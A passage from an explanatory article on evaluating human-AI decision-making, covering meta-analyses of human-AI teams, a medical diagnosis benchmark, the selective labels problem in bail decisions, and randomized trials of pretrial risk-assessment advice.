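Their method starts with a pilot, a small set of tasks done all three ways. It shows how close each of the two comparisons is, and how well the information recorded about a task, such as its running time or the number of failed software tests, predicts what the human or the AI would achieve alone. Each later task then gets one probability of a human-only replay and another of an AI-only replay. Each probability is higher when the missing result is harder to predict or that comparison is harder to settle, and lower when the replay costs more. All else equal, a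 replay that costs four times as much is half as likely.

The method then randomly selects which tasks to replay. For each task, it uses the predicted result and, if the task was replayed, corrects that prediction by the error the replay revealed. A replayed task that had a one-in-five chance of selection represents five similar tasks, so its correction counts five times. This makes the estimates right on average even if the pilot's predictions are poor, although poor predictions make them noisier.

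In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, the method correctly identified the workflow as better than both alternatives in 77.1% of runs. On the same budget, a standard method that accounts for uncertainty and cost, but not for how close each comparison is, did so in 65.1%. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the standard method did better, with a correct result in 44.4% of runs compared with 39.1%.

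Replays work for tasks that can be repeated. Another radiologist can read the same X-ray, and another engineer can attempt the same fix, but a hospital can't treat the same patient again in a different way to compare survival. For such outcomes, evaluators need something like the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues, which can use a single randomised trial to estimate how well each of the three ways of deciding works.

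### The average over hundreds of experiments

The clinical results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as with decision-support tools. The paper put results from different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

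On average, people with AI outperformed people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. The same combinations did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the human or the AI performed better alone. An evaluator could truthfully report either number as the effect of adding AI.

The average combines very different results for tasks on which the human was better and tasks on which the AI was. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the human alone was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone was better. One experiment in the collection found both patterns with the same interface and the same AI accuracy of 73%. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good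 at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The gap persists in newer experiments, although there was some earlier sign that better AI was closing it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled a much larger set of 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

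The second figure rests on only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten of all results measured the AI alone. The other experiments could show that AI helped people, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI alone. AI agents also searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step.

The older analysis is probably the better guide for most of the tools discussed so far, because the newer one left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which include many risk scores and alerts. In both analyses, results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or court.

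Comparing a human-AI combination with whichever of the two scored better alone also introduces a small bias against the combination. If the human and the AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in each experiment, and the leader's score will tend to overstate its ability. Khosravi and Huo's test avoids this by comparing the combination with each of them separately.

Both analyses suggest an alternative that buyers rarely consider, dividing the work so that the person and the AI each do the part they are better at. In the newer analysis, experiments with some division of labour did better against both baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, since those studies may also have differed in other ways.

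### A doctor's score on test cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients in simulated cases. The study's main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. The doctor or AI system starts with a two- or three-sentence summary, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as a gatekeeper and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific request. If the original report doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if treatment would stay largely the same.

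Diagnosing a patient sequentially is harder and more realistic than answering the multiple-choice questions on which AI systems now score close to 100%. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," says Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026).

MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of the journal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and online sources. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

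The choice of baseline alone greatly changes the headline result. The system is nearly four times as accurate as doctors without references, who were the only human comparison in the 2025 version, but only a little over twice as accurate as doctors who can look things up, as they would at work. Even those doctors worked individually, whereas a hospital would usually bring in specialists for a case this strange.

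A human score on test cases therefore doesn't by itself show what would happen in a hospital without the tool. A doctor who misses the diagnosis in a simulation might in practice call a colleague, or see the patient again a week later when the symptoms are clearer. The journal's cases are also a selected group, each with a diagnosis to find, so they can't show how often the system would pursue a rare disease in someone with a passing infection. The outcome measured is a correct diagnosis, which is only an intermediate step toward improving the patient's health.

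The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if doctors used the system, as they would in a hospital that bought it for them, because it only compares AI alone with doctors alone. Doctors using a tool can perform very differently from the tool alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone.

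The Microsoft study still gives a strong reason to try the system on real patients. The system chose its own questions and tests, and it reached the right diagnosis far more often than individual physicians did, on both hard cases and more ordinary ones. Lapid reports that its work-ups also cost less than theirs, so it wasn't simply ordering every available test. It often has the correct answer when a doctor working alone has the wrong one, so its advice could do a lot of good.

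Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The patients will be real and will arrive without a written case file, but the study will measure only agreement and accuracy, not the effect on health, unless the researchers also follow what happens to patients under each way of deciding.

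## When the decision hides the outcome needed to judge it

Microsoft's researchers could mark every answer right or wrong because each journal case came with a published diagnosis. Bail cases have no equivalent. A person in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether that person would have come back if released. This is the selective labels problem again, because the judge's decision determined which outcomes the court could record. An evaluator therefore can't count the judge's false positives or the errors of a rival algorithm that would release some of the people the judge jailed.

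A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid a loan. Similarly, a hospital that doesn't test a patient for a heart attack may never find out whether the patient had one.

### Why released defendants are a poor test

An evaluator could score the algorithm on the people the judge released. Suppose a judge hears 140 cases. On paper, 100 of the defendants look identical, with short criminal records, and the other 40 have longer ones. In the courtroom, the judge notices that 60 of the 100 came with a relative who promises to bring them back, while 40 came alone. The court doesn't record this. The judge jails the 40 who came alone and releases the 60, of whom six (10%) miss court. The judge also releases all 40 defendants with longer records, who all came with relatives, and eight (20%) miss court.

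An algorithm trained on these records estimates the risk at 10% for people with short records and 20% for people with long ones. Its predictions are exactly right when tested on released defendants. It recommends releasing all 100 people with short records and jailing the 40 with long ones, which keeps the number in jail the same. But suppose half of the 40 people who came alone would have missed court.

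| | People released | Missed court dates, estimated from released defendants | Missed court dates, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 100 | 14 | 14 |
| Algorithm | 100 | 10 | 26 |

The evaluator would report that the algorithm cuts missed court dates by 29%, when it would in fact nearly double them.

If the judge had instead jailed those 40 people for something irrelevant, such as their clothes, they would have missed court at the same 10% rate as the others if released, and the algorithm's gain would be real. The court's records would look the same either way, so an evaluator needs more data or an assumption to tell the two situations apart.

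### Filling in the missing outcomes

The simplest remedy needs only the court's records. For each jailed defendant, the evaluator finds released defendants of similar age, charge and criminal history, and uses the rate at which they missed court as the estimate for the jailed defendant. This method assumes no hidden confounding, meaning that jailed defendants, if released, would have missed court as often as released defendants with similar records. In the invented court, this assumption produces the mistaken estimate of 10.

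Every method of filling in missing outcomes needs an assumption. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) compares nine methods on European human rights cases, only some of which reach the Grand Chamber on appeal. One method assumes that the Grand Chamber would have agreed with the lower chamber, and another copies the decision in the most similar Grand Chamber case. Nobody can check either assumption. Experts can also supply the missing outcomes. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient who might have recovered, and *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses clinicians' guesses about such patients to evaluate models. It scores these cases separately from those with a known outcome. This is sensible because the guesses may share the errors of the doctors who made the original decisions.

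The assumption is easier to believe when researchers have everything the decision-maker saw. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, studied four Utah counties where judges make the first bail decision from an electronic file, with no hearing. The researchers obtained the same files, including the arresting officer's written account, and used a language model to turn that text into numbers they could adjust for. Most evaluations of bail decisions involve live hearings, where the judge may notice something that isn't in the file, such as a relative in the courtroom.

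Adopting an algorithm doesn't solve the problem either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a decision-maker, such as a lender, that accepts only people whom a model scores above a threshold and then retrains the model on their outcomes, so each version of the model determines which outcomes the next version can learn from.

### Contraction

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method that avoids filling in missing outcomes. It requires a court where some judges release more people than others and where cases are assigned to judges at random or nearly at random.

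Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court. A stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100, of whom 14 miss court. The evaluator has the algorithm rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk and counts the ten riskiest as jailed. If six of those ten missed court, the remaining 80 include 12 who missed court, two fewer than under the stricter judge. The court has a record of every outcome in this calculation because the algorithm only chooses whom to jail from people a judge released.

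The evaluator must assume that the two judges saw similar defendants, and that the lenient judge was no better than the stricter one at using information missing from the records. The final group of 80 depends partly on the lenient judge, who chose the first ten people to jail. If that judge was unusually good at recognizing dangerous defendants in court, the evaluator will credit the algorithm with the judge's skill.

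Contraction also can't test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge does, or one that would release someone whom that judge jailed. If the most lenient judge heard few cases, the estimate will be noisy.

### Bail in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018), a study of bail in New York City, is the best-known attempt to get around selective labels. The data covered arrests from November 2008 to November 2013 and included 758,027 defendants whom a judge had to decide whether to release. The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final check and worked with the other 554,689. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants in this working set, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

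New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant won't return to court, so the researchers made that the training target. For convenience, they called it "crime" throughout. The drop in "crime" they report for New York is therefore a drop in missed court dates.

The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Its AUROC on released defendants was 0.707, but Kleinberg and colleagues think this figure can't be used to judge whether the algorithm could improve decisions.

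The judges' decisions left room for improvement. The algorithm predicted that the riskiest 1% of defendants had a 62.6% chance of missing court. Judges released 48.5% of them, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

Perhaps the judges knew the risk and released these people anyway, because they thought jail was so harmful that only a higher risk could justify it. If so, a stricter judge should jail the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release. The researchers tested this by dividing judges into five groups by leniency. Which judge heard a case depended on who was working that day, so they compared judges within the same borough, courthouse, month and day of the week. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. The next group jailed another 6.6 of every hundred defendants. These judges could have chosen all of the additional people they jailed from the riskiest 12%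 of defendants, but chose only a third of them from that 12%.

Contraction then gave an estimate of what this cost. All figures in the table are relative to the most lenient group.

| Judges, by leniency | Extra people jailed, per 100 defendants | Cut in missed court dates | Cut if the algorithm had chosen the same number to jail | Extra jailing the algorithm needed to match the judges' cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
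| Second group | 6.6 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
| Third group | 9.6 | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 |
| Fourth group | 13.5 | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 |
| Strictest group | 22.3 | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 |

Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the most lenient judges were unusually good at using hidden information. They trained a model only on people those judges had released, then used it to predict outcomes for people stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had this skill, the model would have predicted too few missed court dates, but its predictions were about right.

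Contraction can only simulate jailing more people. To simulate the algorithm making every decision, the researchers had to fill in outcomes for people the judges had jailed. In this simulation, the algorithm cut missed court dates by 24.7% while jailing the same number of people. It could instead lower the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%, a fall of about 42%, while holding missed dates constant.

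These larger numbers depend on the assumption that failed in the invented court. Kleinberg and colleagues offer several reasons to think it does less damage here. Most of the 24.7% comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are on record. The researchers also tried a very pessimistic assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. They report that the algorithm would still cut missed dates by 14.4%, or jailing by 18.5%. (The rates printed beside those percentages imply smaller cuts, of about 7.5% and 11%, so the exact floor is unclear.)

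A second model was trained to predict the judges' decisions, without data on who missed court. At the second group's jailing rate, jailing the people this model predicted judges would jail cut missed dates by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the judges' actual choices. The model differed from the judges only in that it left out whatever they saw or felt that wasn't in the records, so on average that extra information seems to have made their decisions worse.

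The simulation assumes that judges would follow every recommendation, so it estimates the performance of the AI alone rather than of judges using it. The baseline isn't quite unaided human judgment, since New York judges already received a recommendation from a six-question checklist.

### Did the judges have other goals?

An algorithm that does better on missed court dates might do worse on something else that judges care about. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias, and they spend much of the study looking for it.

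The algorithm trained on missed court dates would also have improved public safety, which judges might quietly consider whatever the law says. At the judges' own release rate, it would have cut rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. Retraining it to predict those violent crimes would have cut them by 57.3%, but missed court dates by only 3.4%. The choice of target therefore matters a great deal, even though the algorithm did better than the judges on every measure.

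Race might also have affected the comparison between the judges and the algorithm. Black and Hispanic people made up 88.9% of those jailed by the judges and 90.1% of those jailed by the algorithm. When the researchers required the algorithm to release all groups at equal rates, its share fell to 82.0%, and it still cut missed court dates by 23.0%.

A judge may have to release a risky defendant because the jail is full, so the researchers also required the algorithm to match the judges' release rate in each borough and quarter of the year. The gains barely changed, and they also remained when the researchers trained the algorithm on cases up to 2012 and tested it on cases from early 2013.

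Family and employment were harder to examine, because the data didn't include them. A judge might release a risky defendant who has small children at home, and would not regard that as a mistake. As indirect evidence, Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those eight followed the guidelines much more often than the others, which the researchers take as a sign that the judges had not already been deciding as well as they could. This evidence is weak, since judges may follow guidelines simply because they are official.

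A national dataset of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties gave similar but smaller results. The algorithm could reduce missed court dates and rearrests together by 18.8%, or reduce jailing by 24.5%. The dataset doesn't identify judges, so the researchers couldn't repeat the contraction test.

Critics can still argue that judges have preferences or private information that none of these checks captured. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) addressed this objection with the same New York data and a method from the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The method allows each judge to have personal preferences and to know things that the records leave out, then tests for patterns of release that no judge with accurate predictions would produce. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes about risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges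 make decisions*. This claim is more modest than the original study's, but it is harder to attribute the result to judges' preferences or private information.

Another objection, raised in the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, is that the researchers treated bail as a choice between release and detention and left out the amount. People who have paid a large bail have a reason to return to court, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what similar people would do if released without having to pay. The study's results only partly answer this objection. Among people released without bail, the riskiest 1% missed court 59.2% of the time, so judges do seem to misjudge risk even when money isn't involved.

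### Imagining a judge who releases everyone

Differences in leniency between judges can also show how many people a court jails needlessly. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If this judge's cases are assigned at random, the misconduct rate among the people released is close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the researchers extrapolate from real judges.

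Suppose two more judges in the invented court each hear 100 defendants with short records. One releases 80, and 16 of them miss court. The other releases 90, and 21 miss court. The original judge released 60, and six missed court. Every ten extra people released add five missed dates, so a judge who released all 100 should see 26. Six of those came from the 60 people the original judge released, so the other 20 must come from the 40 that judge jailed. The remaining 20 people in jail are false positives.

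This works without assuming that a strict judge jails everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus some others. Economists call that assumption monotonicity, and Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, consider it particularly unlikely when the comparison is between decision-makers. Two judges with the same release rate may worry about quite different defendants. (Related methods help with judges' overrides, which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, study.)

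But the extrapolation is only accurate if the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge. The last ten people, whom even that judge jailed, might be much more likely to miss court than the trend suggests. The extrapolation also gives an average for a group, so the court can't use it to identify which 20 people it should have released.

### Reporting a range

An evaluator who doesn't trust the trend still knows that somewhere between none and all of those last ten people would miss court. The lenient judge's cases therefore put the number of missed dates, if everyone with a short record went free, between 21 and 31. These numbers are bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data and the stated assumptions allow. The original judge's cases alone give a wider range, from six to 46. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that the most lenient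 decision-maker's cases give the highest lower bound.

A range can be enough for an evaluator to reject an algorithm. In the invented court, the algorithm would release all 100 of these people, leading to at least 21 missed court dates, while the judge's decisions led to 14.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy generalise this reasoning. For people who look alike on paper,

overall risk = risk among those released + share jailed × δ

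where δ is how much riskier the jailed people are than the released ones. Filling in outcomes from similar cases amounts to setting δ to zero. In the invented court the true value is 40 percentage points, and 10% + 40% × 40% gives the correct 26%. The evaluator can't observe δ but can state limits for it, and then calculate the best and worst performance that an algorithm could have within those limits.

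The limits can come from randomly assigned judges, as they did here, or from a proxy recorded for everyone. For example, a bank can check whether the people it refused a mortgage later defaulted on a credit card, if it assumes that credit card defaults are as informative about them as about the people it accepted. The evaluator can also assume a limit, say that jailed people would miss court at no more than three times the rate of similar released people. In the invented court, that assumption puts the total at 18 or fewer. The true figure is 26, so a range can also mislead when the assumption behind it is wrong.

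An evaluator can report how strong the hidden confounding would have to be to overturn the conclusion, instead of defending one assumption. Rambachan and colleagues call this the breakdown level. With only the original judge's data, the algorithm looks better than the judge unless the 40 people in jail would, if released, miss court at more than twice the released group's 10% rate. Someone who knows the court could say whether that is plausible.

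The researchers tried this on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden confounding, a standard credit score looked more accurate for higher-income people than for lower-income people. They then calculated how much confounding would make that difference disappear. The bank would still have to judge whether its rejected applicants could be unusual enough to produce that much confounding.

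By this standard, as Rambachan and colleagues observe, contraction and the New York study each report one point from a wider range. Newer work has not removed this limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions, and it too can give only bounds when the judge sees information missing from the data. To get a single number, it must assume that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded characteristics.

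### Risk under a stated decision

When someone reports possible child abuse to a hotline, a call worker decides whether to investigate the family. The child welfare agency can see whether anyone reports the family again within six months, but an investigation may itself change that. The agency may therefore have an outcome on record for every case and still not know whether an investigated family would have been reported again without the investigation.

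A model trained in the usual way will underrate the risk for families whom investigations helped, just as past treatment could make patient B look too safe. A call worker who trusts the model may stop investigating such families. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) argue that the model should predict Y(0), the outcome if nobody investigates. They train it only on calls that staff did not investigate.

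Testing the model is harder, because those calls are not typical. Coston and colleagues use a "doubly robust" estimate. With D = 1 for an investigation, s for the predicted risk without one and π for the estimated probability of one, the average of Y(0) over all calls is estimated as

average of s + [(1 − D) ÷ (1 − π)] × (Y − s)

The first term is a prediction for every call. The second corrects it using the prediction errors on calls that staff did not investigate, with more weight on calls of a kind that staff usually investigate. Khosravi and Huo apply the same kind of correction to replayed tasks. With enough data, the estimate is right if either s or π is right. Similar formulas give the model's error rates.

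The researchers first tried this on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew the outcomes with and without treatment. Without treatment, 40% of the cases would have ended badly, but only 17% did, because treatment had lowered the risk in many of them. The doubly robust test selected the right model, while the standard test, which compares predictions with recorded outcomes, selected the wrong one.

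They then used more than 30,000 hotline calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The standard test again favoured the usual model. A test on uninvestigated calls alone showed no difference, and the doubly robust test favoured the new model. Nobody knows the true answer for real families, so the researchers also looked at cases where the county later removed a child from the home. If staff investigated the half of calls that each model scored highest, they would find just over half of these cases with the usual model and 73% with the new one. This supports the new model, but social workers decide whether to remove a child, so the check partly measures agreement with staff.

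Like filling in outcomes for jailed defendants, this method works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the call worker's decision and the family's risk. Coston and colleagues think this assumption may be reasonable, because the county has over 1,000 pieces of information about each call, but they acknowledge that nobody can test it. It could fail if, for example, a caller's frightened voice signaled higher risk and influenced the worker's decision but wasn't recorded. The method also requires that every kind of call had some chance of going uninvestigated, and that investigating one family didn't affect another.

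Even a perfect estimate of Y(0) does not close the gap between risk and benefit that patients A and B illustrated. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into those who would avoid rearrest with or without cash bail, those who would be rearrested either way, those whom bail would stop from offending, and those whom it would push into offending. A risk score doesn't distinguish the people whom bail would stop from those who would be rearrested either way. The researchers propose "triage scores", which also take account of Y(1), the outcome with bail. Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to. But if the value placed on each decision is a sum of separate values for the two outcomes, an evaluator needs only the average of each outcome, which can be estimated from the Utah files.

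## Randomising who sees the tool's advice

An evaluator who estimates what jailed defendants would have done if released needs an assumption that court records can't confirm. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a tool's advice improves a judge's decisions can avoid that assumption by running a trial. In the design that Ben-Michael and colleagues propose, the evaluator randomises whether the judge sees the recommendation in each case. The judge makes the decision either way, so a court can use the design even where the law doesn't let an algorithm decide. The evaluator can then estimate how much the advice changed the number of people who faced cash bail needlessly, though not the number itself.

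### Odd and even case numbers

In Dane County, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case, but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that only the clerk knew which numbers were coming, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. This makes the assignment as good as random, which is the first thing the design requires.

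The evaluator must also assume that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision, here the choice between cash bail and a signature bond. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) watched several sessions and, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe a courtroom where this assumption could fail. Staff also gave the printout to the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, and the judge often encouraged them to refer to it while the arrested person was in the room. Someone who hears that a formula rates them as dangerous might behave differently afterwards, though it seems unlikely that many would.

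A more serious worry is that the judge also makes other decisions, such as how much bail to set and whether to order monitoring. Suppose the printout leads a judge to order GPS monitoring for some people on signature bonds, and the monitoring stops them from committing crimes. Fewer released people will then commit crimes in the cases where the judge saw the advice, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that the judge got better at choosing whom to release.

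Finally, the advice in one case must not affect another case. A person arrested twice might have an even number the first time and an odd number the second, so the researchers analysed only each person's first arrest in the study. The judge could still learn something from one printout and use it in the next case.

### How subtraction recovers the change in false positives

The court can't count false positives, because it never sees what people with cash bail would have done on a signature bond. It can count true negatives, the people who got a signature bond and committed no crime. Everyone who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond belongs to one group or the other:

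true negatives + false positives = cases with Y(0) = 0

Random assignment makes the right-hand side the same in both arms of the trial, apart from luck. If the advice reduces the number of true negatives, it must therefore increase the number of false positives by the same amount:

false positives with advice − false positives without = true negatives without − true negatives with advice

(In the journal version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues print this equation with a sign reversed, but the theorem they derive from it is correct.)

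In an invented trial with 1,000 cases in each arm, the court's records might look like this.

| | Judge alone | Judge with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime (true negatives) | 600 | 570 | −30 |
| Signature bond, new crime (false negatives) | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Cash bail (false and true positives together) | 250 | 300 | +50 |

False negatives fell by 20, and false positives must have risen by 30. The evaluator doesn't know how many of the 250 people to whom the unaided judge gave cash bail would have stayed out of trouble, but the rise is 30 whatever the number. If it was 100, each arm had 700 people who would have stayed out of trouble, and the judge with the advice gave cash bail to 130 of them. If it was 200, each arm had 800 such people, and the judge with the advice gave cash bail to 230 of them.

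Whether the advice helped depends on the loss ratio, w, because the advice changes the total loss by 30w − 20 per 1,000 cases. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the advice adds harm equal to ten mistakes. It reduces the total loss only if w is below 2/3, so a court that considers needless bail half as bad as a new crime should want the advice.

The evaluator scores each case 1 if the person got a signature bond and committed a crime, −w if the person got a signature bond and didn't, and 0 if the person got cash bail. The average score in the arm with the advice minus the average in the arm without it is the change in loss per case. With w = 1, the totals here are −440 with the advice and −450 without it, which gives the same ten extra mistakes.

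### Why the algorithm alone gets only a range

The trial has no arm in which the algorithm decides, but an evaluator can still compute its recommendation for every case and compare it with the judge's decision. When the algorithm and the judge agree, they make the same mistakes, so those cases don't affect the comparison.

Suppose that in the arm without the advice, the algorithm would have demanded cash bail from 200 of the 750 people who got signature bonds. The court knows what those 200 did. If 50 of them committed a crime, the algorithm would have avoided 50 false negatives and added 150 false positives. Suppose the algorithm would also have given signature bonds to 90 of the 250 people to whom the judge gave cash bail. Nobody knows what those 90 would have done with signature bonds. If none of them would have committed a crime, the algorithm would have avoided 90 false positives, but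 if all of them would have, it would have added 90 false negatives.

| Algorithm compared with the judge, per 1,000 cases | If none of the 90 would offend | If all 90 would offend |
|---|---|---|
| Change in false negatives | −50 | +40 |
| Change in false positives | +60 | +150 |
| Change in total mistakes | +10 | +190 |

These bounds show that the algorithm makes more false positives and more mistakes in total than the judge, but not which of them makes more false negatives. They also don't show which is better for a court with a low loss ratio w. In the algorithm's best case, its total loss minus the judge's is 60w − 50, so the algorithm might be better if w is below 5/6.

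In the other arm, judges see the advice and may give signature bonds to more of the people the algorithm would release. The court then records what those people do. Because the two arms contain similar people, the evaluator can use these outcomes to narrow the range of possible results in both. The range is narrowest when the judge and the algorithm rarely disagree, particularly about people the algorithm would release.

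The same method works for any algorithm whose recommendations an evaluator can compute from the files, including one built after the trial.

### Results from Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied these methods to 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year, about 40% of the cases the trial eventually enrolled. They describe the results as an illustration of the method, ahead of the final analysis. In the 943 cases without the advice, the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation 284 times, or 30%. In 195 of those 284 cases, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the tool's recommendation was generally harsher than the judge's decision.

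The judge agreed with the tool more often after seeing its advice, but gave 705 signature bonds in each arm of the trial. The advice therefore seems to have influenced who got cash bail without changing how many people did.

These changes brought no clear improvement. None of the differences in false positives, false negatives or total mistakes was statistically significant, either overall or separately for men, women, white people and non-white people. Imai and colleagues published counts from a slightly earlier version of the data. Without the advice, 211 people got a signature bond and committed a new crime, and 494 got one and did not. With the advice, the numbers were 202 and 503. A direct comparison suggests 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases with the advice, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about nine fewer to five or six more, so the interim data are compatible with either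 a useful gain or a real loss.

The tool did worse when treated as the decision-maker. It would have produced significantly more false positives than the judge alone, while the difference in false negatives was unclear. Total mistakes were significantly higher only for non-white arrestees. Across all arrestees, the judge alone was clearly better if a needless demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool alone was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

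Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a language model, Llama 3, in place of the tool. Its decisions, too, would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge's. This is weak evidence of what AI could do now, because Llama 3 dates from 2024 and the researchers gave it only the inputs to the tool's formula, without the police officer's account of the arrest that the judge reads.

They then looked for types of case in which the judge should see the advice. The best rule they found was to show it only when the tool gave fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime and also flagged a risk of violence. Even this rule would prevent only about one mistake in every 100 cases.

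### The final report

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the whole trial, which assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed people for two years. The advice influenced decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the printout and 58% when the judge didn't. Most of the difference came from bail of $500 or less, which judges set for 30% of these people with the printout and 19% without it.

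But 28% of people in cases with the advice were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in cases without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advice also had no detectable effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The full data support the interim finding that the advice brought no significant benefit. The summary doesn't evaluate the tool making decisions alone, so the finding that it does worse than the judge when used that way is still based on the interim data.

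Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the tool may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. Second, cash bail may hardly affect behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way.

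If the second explanation is right, even an excellent tool could have achieved little, because a changed decision would rarely have changed the outcome. Suppose better advice changed the decision for 10% of people, and bail made a difference to one in 20 of them. The advice would then change the outcome for one person in 200. A tool that could identify the people whom bail deters would do better, but the Public Safety Assessment is not designed to do that.

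### When a correct decision prevents nothing

The 5% estimate also shows a weakness in counting false positives and false negatives, because both depend on Y(0) alone. If someone would commit a crime on a signature bond, cash bail counts as the correct decision, even if that person would pay the bail and commit the same crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that accounting for both potential outcomes generally requires stronger assumptions.

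It can change the verdict on a tool. In the invented trial, the advice led the judge to demand cash bail from 20 more people who would have offended without bail. If about 5% of people are deterrable and a little over a quarter commit new crimes, as in Dane County, bail might stop one in five of those 20. The advice would then prevent four crimes, but 50 more people would have to find the money or stay in jail. A court with a loss ratio of 1/2 would have approved of the advice based on the earlier count of mistakes. The same court, weighing crimes prevented against demands for bail, would approve only if it considered one crime at least as bad as 12 or 13 such demands.

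*Triage Score*, by Imai and colleagues, is an attempt to build this second kind of accounting into the evaluation. The court assigns a numerical loss to cash bail and one to a new crime after each decision. It can add a penalty for regret, for example when it demands bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime without it. An evaluator then estimates the average total loss under each way of deciding.

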